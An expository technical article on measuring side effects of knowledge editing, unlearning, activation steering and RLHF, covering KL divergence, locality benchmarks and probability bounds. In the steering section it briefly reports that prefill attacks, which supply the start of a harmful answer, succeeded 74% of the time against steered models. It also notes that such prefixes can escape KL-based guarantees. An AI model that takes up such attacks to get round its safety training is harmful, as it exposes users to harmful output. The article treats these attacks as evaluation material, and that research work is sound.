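# Measuring the side effects of targeted changes to language models beyond next-token divergence

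## Four ways to change a model, and what counts as a side effect

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it at great expense on a very large body of writing, and afterwards they often want to change one thing about it, such as an outdated fact, a copyrighted book it can recite, or a habit of refusing harmless requests. They can use four families of methods. Knowledge editing rewrites a single stored fact. Unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data. Activation steering pushes the network's internal state in a chosen direction while it runs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model towards answers that people prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

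Each of these interventions turns a base model into a modified model that is supposed to differ from it only in the targeted respect. A side effect is a change in behaviour that the intervention was not meant to cause and does not logically imply. *Locality*, also called *specificity*, is the degree to which behaviour outside the target stays the same.

### How a model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prefix, meaning the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, the GPT models that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied put "Seattle" first. To produce a whole answer, a program picks one token from the distribution (the most probable one, or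 a random draw), appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each token a model writes becomes part of the prefix for all later tokens, so an early mistake can alter everything after it. Teacher forcing can hide this effect because the tester scores the model on a fixed reference text and supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step, whatever the model would have written. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". If the tester supplies "Massachusetts", the model will probably get the rest right regardless of the question.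 On-policy sampling can reveal the effect because the model continues from its own output, as it does in use.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how scores for knowledge edits change when the test switches from teacher forcing to the model's own output. With a task instruction before each question, the switch lowered the scores of the editing methods ROME from 93% to 85% and WISE from 84% to 59%. With bare questions, ROME lost only two points. Answer length had a larger effect. On bare questions, ROME scored 95% when the test stopped at the length of the correct answer, but 48% when the model wrote until it stopped by itself, because edited models often gave the right answer and then continued with repetition or false statements. The paper's headline fall, from about 96% to 38.5%, combines these changes with others, so teacher forcing accounts for only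 part of it. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats scoring on the model's own output as a core metric.

### KL divergence

All four fields use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to express how far one distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens $w$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose a prompt asks which city contains the Champ de Mars, the park beside the Eiffel Tower, and only two answers are possible. The base model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Rome 0.1, and the modified model gives each 0.5. With the base model first, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. With the modified model first, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5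 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats.

KL divergence weights each answer by its probability under the first model, so the order of the models determines whether the answers favoured before or after the change count most. The order varies even within knowledge editing. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) puts the unedited model first in its measure of side effects, while the KL term in ROME puts the edited model first. Two reported divergences are comparable only if they use the same order.

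### The four interventions

**Knowledge editing.** ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Eiffel Tower, city, Paris. To find where a model holds such facts, they garbled the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored single internal states and watched which ones brought it back. This pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the name. ROME treats the weight matrix $W$ of one such layer as a lookup table. A key vector $k_*$ stands for the subject, and the layer returns a value vector that carries what the model has stored about it. An optimiser searches for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Rome", while a KL term keeps its predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones. The edit itself is then a single formula:

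$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between $v_*$ and the layer's old output. One source of side effects is that the edit also shifts the layer's output for any other key $k$, by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^T C^{-1} k$. If another subject's key overlaps with the tower's in this sense, the edit applies part of the same shift to that subject.

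**Unlearning.** The developer chooses a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Training then usually minimises a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, in the form given in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026). *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes variants that include gradient difference, which makes the forget answers less likely while training normally on retain examples, and a version that replaces the retain loss with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model's next-token distributions.

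What counts as a side effect of unlearning depends on what "unlearning" means. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should apply only when the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Much work under that name instead suppresses a topic or trains the model to refuse. Suppose that a model learned some of its general skill at mathematics from reasoning examples that its developer had no right to use. If the goal is to match a retrained model, and that model would lack this part of the skill, then losing it is part of a successful deletion. If the developer only wanted the model to stop reproducing those examples, the same loss is a side effect.

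**Activation steering** leaves the weights unchanged and, while the model runs, adds a vector to the activations, the internal numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that this vector is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting groups of examples. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) change the activation $h$ to $h + \alpha \bar{n} v$, where $v$ is the direction, $\alpha$ the strength and $\bar{n}$ a scale factor for the layer. They do this at every token of the prompt and the answer. Across three models and 67 behaviours, they found that steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average.

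**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.** In the usual form, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its score serves as a reward $r$. The model writes answers on-policy, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To keep the model $\pi$ from drifting anywhere the reward happens to lead, the objective subtracts its divergence from a frozen reference model, usually the base model:

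$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. This intervention has the vaguest target of the four, because the reward is a stand-in for what people want. If the raters favour long answers, the model's answers may get longer even if nobody intended that.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Researchers who study model editing often use false facts, because a model that asserts one after the edit must have got it from the edit. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) use an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The edit is meant to make the model answer "Rome" however someone asks which city the tower is in. It also logically requires other changes, such as the tower's country becoming Italy. The tower's height and year of completion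 do not depend on its city, so a change in either would be a side effect.

"Nothing else changes" is therefore the wrong standard for an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark with six criteria for testing the further changes that an edit implies, which it calls ripple effects. The table applies these criteria to the tower. Its last two columns give the accuracy the paper reports for edits to well-known subjects in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The first of these columns is for ROME, and the second is for a baseline that leaves the weights alone and states the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that".

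| Criterion | Requirement | Example | ROME | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow from the edit hold | The tower is in Italy | 22% | 57% |
| Compositionality I | The edit combines with facts about the new object | The mayor of the tower's city is Rome's mayor | 37% | 85% |
| Compositionality II | The edit combines with facts that lead to the subject | The best-known work of Gustave Eiffel's firm stands in Rome | 16% | 68% |
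| Subject aliasing | The edit holds under other names | "La tour Eiffel" is in Rome | 100% | 100% |
| Preservation | Other entries in a list survive an addition | A newly added architect does not displace the old ones | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the subject survive | The height stays the same | 21% | 78% |

Four of the six criteria require the edit to spread, and between two thirds and four fifths of the benchmark's queries belong to those four. A method that changed the answer to one question and left everything else unchanged would therefore fail most of the test. ROME failed to make most of the implied changes, which makes the edit incomplete. It also did not preserve most of the unrelated facts about the same subject, which is a side effect in the strict sense. This second result is more striking because Cohen and colleagues kept only queries that the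 model had answered correctly before the edit. They also read 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, across all the criteria. The model gave its old answer in about a fifth of them, and in the rest it declined to answer or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer.

Newer methods preserve unrelated facts better, but their edits still often fail to carry over to the facts they imply. On 100 edits to popular subjects, *SUIT* (2025) reports 60% relation specificity for the editor AlphaEdit and 50% for its own method, with logical generalisation at 21% and 26%. Small differences like these mean little because the benchmark scores only edits that succeeded, which can differ between methods. For example, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that its averages cover different subsets of between 18 and 99 edits.

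The benchmark also tests only facts within two steps of the edited one. Cohen and colleagues note that it would not reveal whether an edit to the capital of France had changed the model's answer about the population of Poland. The term "ripple effect" can also confuse readers, because Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, use it for unwanted spread, such as a loss of knowledge about allergies after a model unlearns virology. That is close to the opposite of what Cohen and colleagues mean by it.

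The park is a harder case than the height. The tower cannot be in Rome and also beside the Champ de Mars if the Champ de Mars is in Paris. Once the edit puts the tower in Rome, either the park is not beside the tower or it is not in Paris, and logic alone doesn't determine which. The difficulty shows in the survey instructions of Rosati and colleagues, under which a passage that puts the park in Rome earns the top rating for agreement with the new fact and the bottom rating for agreement with the old ones. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trace such cases to two gaps in how researchers pose the problem. A bare edit comes without the context that would help to interpret it, and many edits are compatible with several possible worlds, with no accepted way to choose among them.

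The park's move is probably unwanted. Moving only the tower changes one fact about what stands next to what, whereas moving the park too means changing the park's address and its other neighbours, which the edit doesn't require. But this is a judgement about what the editor meant, and a tester needs to make it before looking at the results.

### Where a side effect can hide

The most familiar kind of hidden side effect appears on prompts other than those tested. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome and found that mentioning the Louvre could then lead it to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Tests limited to questions about museums would have missed this.

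A side effect can also appear later in an answer that begins well. One passage that Rosati and colleagues collected from an edited model describes the iPod as a Nintendo product in one sentence and an Apple product in the next. Comparing the original and edited models' distributions right after the prompt covers only the first token of such a passage.

Side effects can also appear in a third place, the later turns of a conversation. An edited model might put the tower in Rome when first asked, but put the park there only when the user later asks for a walking route. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues list multi-turn conversations among the cases that still need study, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) studies unlearning in that setting.

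Finally, many models now use tools to search, run code, send messages and make bookings. Suppose a user asks such a model for a hotel near the Champ de Mars. It replies, as the base model would have, that it has found a room a short walk from the park, but the booking request it sent is for a hotel in Rome.

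## What each field's standard measure computes

Researchers in the four fields compute KL divergence on different text, at different positions and in different directions. They also use other scores, and the best-known score for side effects in unlearning does not include KL divergence.

### Knowledge editing

The usual locality test for an edit uses prompts about subjects that resemble the edited one. CounterFact, the benchmark Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME, contains 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. Each comes with neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the original answer. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, such a prompt might be "The Arc de Triomphe is in the city of", and the right answer is still Paris.

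Let $o^c$ be the correct answer (Paris), $o^*$ the answer the edit introduced (Rome) and $P^*$ the edited model's next-token distribution. The *neighbourhood score* is the share of prompts on which $P^*(o^c) > P^*(o^*)$. The *neighbourhood magnitude* is the average of $P^*(o^c) - P^*(o^*)$.

Suppose the base model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 after the Arc de Triomphe prompt and Rome 0.02. If the edit changes these to 0.10 and 0.08, the prompt still counts as a success in the neighbourhood score, although the difference has dropped from 0.58 to 0.02. Now suppose Paris and Rome keep their probabilities, but "Vatican" rises from 0.01 to 0.30 and the remaining words become less likely. Neither the neighbourhood score nor the difference changes. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added the neighbourhood KL divergence to cover such cases. It is $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P^*)$, where $P$ and $P^*$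 are the base and edited models' distributions over the whole vocabulary. In the Vatican example it is about 0.53 nats.

Their benchmark, CounterFact+, also changes the prompts by putting the edited statement before each one, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Arc de Triomphe is in the city of". It does this because mentioning the edited subject can cause errors that a bare question does not, as when the model said Obama was born in Rome after the Louvre edit. The scores fell sharply. The table gives the results for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers, and the fine-tuning baseline trains one layer with a limit on how far each weight may move.

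| GPT-J | Neighbourhood score, CounterFact | Neighbourhood score, CounterFact+ | Magnitude, CounterFact | Magnitude, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 79% | 54% | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 0.07 | −0.02 |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, because naming the wrong city just before the question is misleading in itself. The edits account for the rest of the fall. The fall was steeper in the smaller GPT-2 XL, where ROME dropped from 76% to 14% and the unedited model from 78% to 52%. The new prompts also reversed the ranking of the methods. Fine-tuning had the best neighbourhood score of any editing method on CounterFact+ in all three models tested, though it generalises less well than ROME and MEMIT to rephrasings of the edited fact.

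The published KL values for ROME on GPT-J rise about fivefold, from 0.0000035 to 0.000018, but both are too small to be sums over the vocabulary. On the CounterFact+ prompts, ROME moved the average magnitude from 0.11 to −0.12. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound that links KL divergence to changes in probability, a shift of that size requires a divergence of at least about 0.026 nats. Most likely, the code averaged over the vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens instead of summing. A constant factor of this kind doesn't affect comparisons within the study, but the values are not comparable with KL figures from other work.

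### Unlearning

The best-known unlearning score comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 200 authors made up by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. *TOFU* trains models on all 200 authors, then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictional, testers know that the models learned about them only from this training.

*Model utility* is the benchmark's score for side effects. It is calculated from three numbers for each of three question sets, which are progressively less related to the forget set: questions about the remaining invented authors (the retain set), questions about real authors, and a general knowledge test called World Facts.

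The first is the probability of the correct answer. On the retain set this is $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $|a|$ its length in tokens, so that long answers do not score lower merely for being long. On the other two sets it is the correct option's share of the total probability of several options. The second number is ROUGE-L recall, for which the model writes its own answer. It measures how much of the reference answer appears, in the same order, in what the model wrote. The third is based on the truth ratio, which compares a set $A$ of wrong answers with a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the right one:

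$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in A} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

The utility score uses $\max(0, 1-R)$, so that higher is better. It then takes the harmonic mean of all nine numbers, which a single bad result can pull well below the ordinary average. For example, eight values of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.48 and an ordinary average of 0.81.

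Later papers do not all use the same formula for the truth ratio. *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the wrong answers' scores, which is never larger than the arithmetic mean used in the original. If the wrong answers score 0.4 and 0.1 and the right answer scores 0.5, the original ratio is 0.5 and the later one is 0.4. Two papers could therefore report different utilities for the same model.

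A more serious weakness is that all nine numbers compare the modified model with reference answers rather than with the base model, so utility can go up after unlearning. *TULIP* (2026) cites an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B that scored 0.690, compared with 0.627 for the original model. It attributes such cases mainly to the probability terms, which can rise while the written answers stay the same or get worse.

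*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) reports results that fit that explanation. It compares a model that had unlearned 20 authors by gradient difference with one that was never trained on those authors. On questions about real authors, the unlearned model had a lower ROUGE-L score (0.82 against 0.92) but higher probability (0.56 against 0.43) and truth-ratio (0.73 against 0.57) scores. *TULIP* removes this artefact by averaging ROUGE-L over the three sets and dropping the other six numbers, but the new score does not change when a correct answer becomes much less probable and remains the model's first choice. Maini and colleagues had included probabilities partly to detect such changes.

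A tester can also learn little from utility without knowing that the intervention worked. Hossain and Kagal used three editing methods for unlearning, with "dummy" as the new answer to every forget question. ROME's utility was 0.15. WISE's was 0.61, almost the same as that of the model that had never seen the forget set. But WISE's edits did not take effect when the model generated text, and it kept giving the answers it was meant to forget.

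*TOFU* uses KL divergence as a training loss. One of its baseline unlearning methods adds a KL penalty, with the original model as the first argument, averaged over every position of retain-set text. In Hossain and Kagal's runs, this method ended with a utility of 0.000. The penalty was evidently too weak to offset the forget loss, which has no lower limit.

### Activation steering

Steering studies often measure KL on text that has nothing to do with the behaviour they steer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, take a set $N$ of neutral sentences from Wikipedia and compute

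$$K = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the unsteered model's distribution for the token after sentence $x$, and $p_T$ the steered model's. They use $K$ as a budget. For each steering direction they read off the effect at the strength where $K$ reaches a fixed value, so that no direction wins merely by disturbing the model more. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the same order of models and also divides the average KL by the size of the steering effect. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a KL check is part of how the benchmark generates steering directions, and the benchmark gives results without the check as well.

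Other work trains a model to keep this divergence low. In KL-then-steer, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 200,000 harmless conversations to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{LLM}_v(x) \,\|\, \mathrm{LLM}(x))\big]$$

Here $v$ is a randomly drawn steering vector, $\mathrm{LLM}_v$ is the model with that vector added, and $\mathrm{LLM}$ is the original model. The steered model comes first, which reverses the order in $K$. After training, they steered the model towards refusing harmful requests.

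The KL-then-steer experiments measured answer quality with GPT-4 grades rather than KL. GPT-4 graded the model's replies to the 80 multi-turn questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversational fluency and helpfulness. The original model scored 6.53. Strong steering cut the score to 4.67, and the same steering after KL-then-steer training gave 5.17, so the training recovered about a quarter of the loss. Attacks that write the start of a harmful answer for the model succeeded 74% of the time in both steered models. At a lower steering strength, the training recovered most of the loss, raising the score from 6.05 to 6.43.

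A judge of this kind reads complete answers and can give separate scores for fluency and for relevance, meaning whether the answer addresses the question. But it scores each answer on its own, so a fluent, relevant steered answer can get full marks even if it is quite different from what the base model would have written.

A fluency check that takes less compute scores the steered model's text with the unsteered model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the average of $-\ln P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ over an answer, where $P$ is the unsteered model's distribution. On average, this equals the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \parallel P)$ plus the entropy of $Q$, where $Q$ is the steered model's distribution and its entropy measures how varied the output is. Repetitive text has low entropy, so it can get a good score. The paper limits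 the calculation to the first 50 tokens to keep answers of different lengths comparable. One of its methods lengthened answers from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at high strengths, so the check covers only about a twentieth of the text in those answers.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the modified model, usually called the policy, writes the text on which researchers measure KL. The divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an average over the policy's own responses:

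$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

An exact value would require every possible response, so training programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimators. With $r_t$ as the reference model's probability for the token actually written, divided by the policy's, they are

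$$\mathrm{K1}_t = -\ln r_t \qquad\qquad \mathrm{K3}_t = r_t - 1 - \ln r_t$$

If the policy gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model 0.25, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. If the policy gave it 0.2 and the reference model 0.4, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31. Over many samples, both average to the same divergence, and K3 usually fluctuates less. In training, however, subtracting K1 from the reward pushes the model in the right direction on average and gave stable training, while subtracting K3 instead led to collapse. The same logged KL can therefore come from runs with different penalties, or from a run with no penalty, such as one in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* that logged the divergence throughout.

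It can also be unclear whether a KL figure is per token or for the whole response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual penalty as one term per token, while the code in *RLHF Book* sums the terms over the response. For a 400-token response, an average of 0.05 nats per token is a total of 20 nats. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines the KL in its training log as the mean divergence between the current and reference policies, which could mean either.

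### The four fields side by side

The table describes the typical measure in each field. Whether a low value of the last measure prevents harm is a separate question.

| Field and measure | Which prompts | Who wrote the prefix | Which positions | Direction of KL | How results are averaged | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing: neighbourhood KL | Questions about similar subjects, in CounterFact+ after the edited statement | The benchmark's authors | First token after the prompt | Base model first | Mean over prompts | The rest of the answer; distant topics |
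| Unlearning: TOFU utility | Questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts | The benchmark for probabilities; the tested model for ROUGE-L | All tokens of the answer | None in the score; base model first in the training loss | Per answer, then harmonic mean of nine numbers | Any comparison with the base model; long answers |
| Steering: mean next-token KL | Neutral or harmless text | The dataset's authors | First token after the text | Usually base model first; modified model first in KL-then-steer | Mean over texts | The rest of the answer; prompts close to the steered behaviour |
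| Reinforcement learning: KL penalty | Training prompts | The modified model | Every token of the response | Modified model first | Sum or mean over tokens, then mean over responses | Other prompts; answers the model has stopped giving |

The direction of the divergence matters most when an intervention removes a behavior. Suppose a base model attaches a safety warning to 10% of its answers, and the modified model never does but is otherwise the same. The divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, with the modified model first, but it is infinite with the base model first, because the modified model gives a probability of zero to answers with the warning.

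### Three levels of control in one study

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these measures to test a method meant to stop models from reciting passages of their training data. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the model's internal state. The method rewrites the vectors of a few neurons so that they contribute less to the score of the passage's next word, while changing the scores of all other words as little as possible. The test used 634 passages that OLMo-7B could recite. After up to five such changes per passage, 24% could still be recovered in at least one of 21 attempts, compared with 32% for an earlier method, REVS.

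Three checks measured side effects at different distances from the edit. The nearest used other sentences in which the suppressed word is the correct next token and the unedited model predicts it. The middle check measured next-token KL divergence, with the unedited model as the first argument, at 20 random places in ordinary text per edit. The farthest measured how well the model predicted Wikipedia text and how it scored on three question sets covering common sense, science and facts.

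In the two broader checks, KL on random text averaged only 0.0004 nats, and accuracy on the question sets moved by less than 0.4 percentage points. In the nearest check, the edited model got 19% of the predictions wrong, compared with 4% for REVS. With up to 20 changes per passage, it got 53% wrong, while KL on random text was only 0.002 nats. A word that is rarely the right one at a random place in a text contributes little to an average over random places, even if the edit has badly damaged the model's ability to predict it.

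These figures are for single edits, with the original weights restored between edits. When the researchers left 100 edits in place, the broad checks also showed damage. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 1.5 to 108 from 16.6, depending on the order of the edits.

The study also tried activation steering for the same purpose, which left a similar share of passages recoverable (28%). Its KL on random text was 0.068 nats, about 160 times that of the edits. It lowered accuracy on two of the question sets by 1 and 1.5 points, so the higher KL went with more general harm. Yet it spoiled only 8% of the predictions in the nearest check, less than half as many as the edits. KL therefore ranked the two interventions in the opposite order from the nearest check, even though both KL values came from the same model and the same random contexts, with the unedited model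 as the first argument. Sadeghi and Becker similarly warn that directions with equal $K$, their budget, may disrupt particular tasks to different degrees. KL values from an editing paper and a reinforcement learning paper usually differ in text, positions and direction, so equal values from the two are not evidence of equal damage.

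## What a small next-token divergence does and does not guarantee

Two models can have identical next-token distributions right after a prompt and still write different answers. To draw conclusions about complete answers, a tester needs the divergence at every position, measured on text from the right model. The total limits how much the probability of any event can have changed, but that limit isn't much use unless the total is very small.

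### From one token to a whole response

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two models' distributions over complete responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. As in the reinforcement learning formula, the whole-response divergence is an average over responses sampled from $P$. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the quantity being averaged is a sum with one term per token, $\ln (P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})/Q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}))$.

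Now fix a prefix $y_{<t}$ and average the term for position $t$ over the possible next tokens. Since $P$ picks the next token, this average is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that prefix. Averaging over prefixes as well gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

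The token that ends a response counts as a position, so the rule also covers responses of different lengths. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) treats them this way. The single-position divergence right after the prompt is the term for $t = 1$. No term can be negative, so the whole-response divergence is at least as large as this term, and it can be much larger.

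In a whole-response divergence, the prefixes come from whichever model is listed first. Choosing the order therefore also determines whose text to use, as Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. The tester needs responses written by the base model if it comes first, and by the modified model otherwise.

In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summed next-token divergences with the steered model first, but on text from the unsteered model. Their own steering method scored 47.5 nats per response, and an earlier method scored 304. They warn that these sums are not whole-response divergences, because steering also changes which prefixes the model reaches.

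The measured divergence can be much larger on the steered model's text than on the base model's. Suppose the base model opens one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly" and the steered model opens one in 10 that way. The two models differ by 20 nats over the rest of the answer after that opening, and don't differ after any other. The rest of the answer then contributes, on average, 0.1 × 20 = 2 nats on the steered model's text but only 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 nats on the base model's.

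### How far the probability of an event can move

An event here is anything that a complete response either does or does not do, such as placing a park in Rome or insulting the user. Suppose the event has probability $p$ under the first model and $q$ under the second. Sorting responses into those with the event and those without it throws away information, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the general fact that this cannot increase a KL divergence. The divergence on the event alone is therefore a lower bound for the whole response:

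$$\mathrm{kl}(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

Pinsker's inequality connects this with the change in probability. Its form for two outcomes, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives and sharpens, is $\mathrm{kl}(p \,\|\, q) \ge 2(p-q)^2$. Putting the two together, for every event,

$$|p - q| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)/2}$$

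The total variation distance between the models is the largest value of $|p-q|$ over all events. To guarantee that no event's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01, so the whole-response divergence must be at most 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 nats. The table gives the same calculation for other limits, with the average divergence per token in a 400-token response.

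| Whole-response KL (nats) | Average per token over 400 tokens | Largest possible change in any event's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0000005 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.005 | 0.0000125 | 5 points |
| 0.02 | 0.00005 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 0.00125 | 50 points |
| 2 | 0.005 | 100 points |

Once the divergence reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much the probability of an event can change. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still does, but at 6 nats its limit is 99.9 percentage points.

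A tester who knows nothing else about an event needs a limit of 0.0002 nats to be sure that its probability has moved by no more than one percentage point. A change from 50% to 51% produces a divergence of almost exactly that size, and *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (2025) uses events close to 50% to prove that the inequality is tight.

The guarantee holds for each prompt separately. An average of 0.0002 nats over many prompts could consist of 0.2 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and zero on the rest, and on that one prompt the probability of an event could move by 32 points. The guarantee also assumes that the program samples tokens from the distributions that the tester compared. Some programs always take the most probable token instead. If the base model gives Paris 50.1% and Rome 49.9%, and the modified model reverses those probabilities, the divergence is 0.000008 nats,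 but the answer from such a program changes from Paris to Rome every time.

Developers often limit the divergence at each token rather than over the whole response. If the divergence is at most $\delta$ after every prefix, then by the chain rule the total over $T$ tokens is at most $T\delta$, and no event's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{T\delta/2}$. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) uses the example of 4,096 tokens and a $\delta$ of 0.0001. Those values allow a total divergence of 0.41 nats and a change in probability of up to 45 percentage points.

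The paper bounds how wrong a training program can be about the benefit of an update when a slightly different copy of the model wrote the training text. With rewards between 0 and 1, the classical limit on this error is 1,677 for the same values. The paper's best limit from KL alone is 8.2, even with a whole-response divergence of only 0.01 nats. The true error cannot be close to either limit, so neither is informative at this length.

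A small whole-response divergence doesn't limit the largest token-level divergence either. Li and colleagues prove this with a prefix that the first model reaches with probability $p$, after which the two models differ by 1 nat on the next token. If they agree everywhere else, the whole-response divergence is $p$ nats, and $p$ can be arbitrarily small. This matters when someone other than the model can supply the prefix, as in the attacks that Stickland and colleagues used, because the start of a harmful answer may be very rare in the model's own text.

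### A wrong fact at token 40

Suppose an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a user asks for a description of the Champ de Mars. The answer is 100 tokens long. The original and edited models have the same next-token distributions for the first 39 tokens. At token 40, which names the park's city, the edit lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.50 and raises that of "Rome" from 0.05 to 0.50. After that, the two models again have the same distributions when given the same prefix.

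With the base model first, the divergence at token 40 is

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.50} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.50} \approx 0.49 \text{ nats}$$

All other terms in the chain rule are zero, so this is also the whole-response divergence. The usual measures give very different impressions of the same edit:

| Measure | Value (nats) |
|---|---|
| Single-position divergence right after the prompt | 0 |
| Divergence at token 40 | 0.49 |
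| Whole-response divergence | 0.49 |
| Per-token divergence | 0.005 |

Only the whole-response figure gives a useful guarantee. Through Pinsker's inequality, it limits the change to at most 50 percentage points, close to the actual change of 45. The per-token figure depends on how much unaffected text surrounds the error. In a 1,000-token answer with the same mistake, it would be 0.0005 nats. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes shifts concentrated on few tokens after reinforcement learning, so this dilution can also occur outside knowledge editing.

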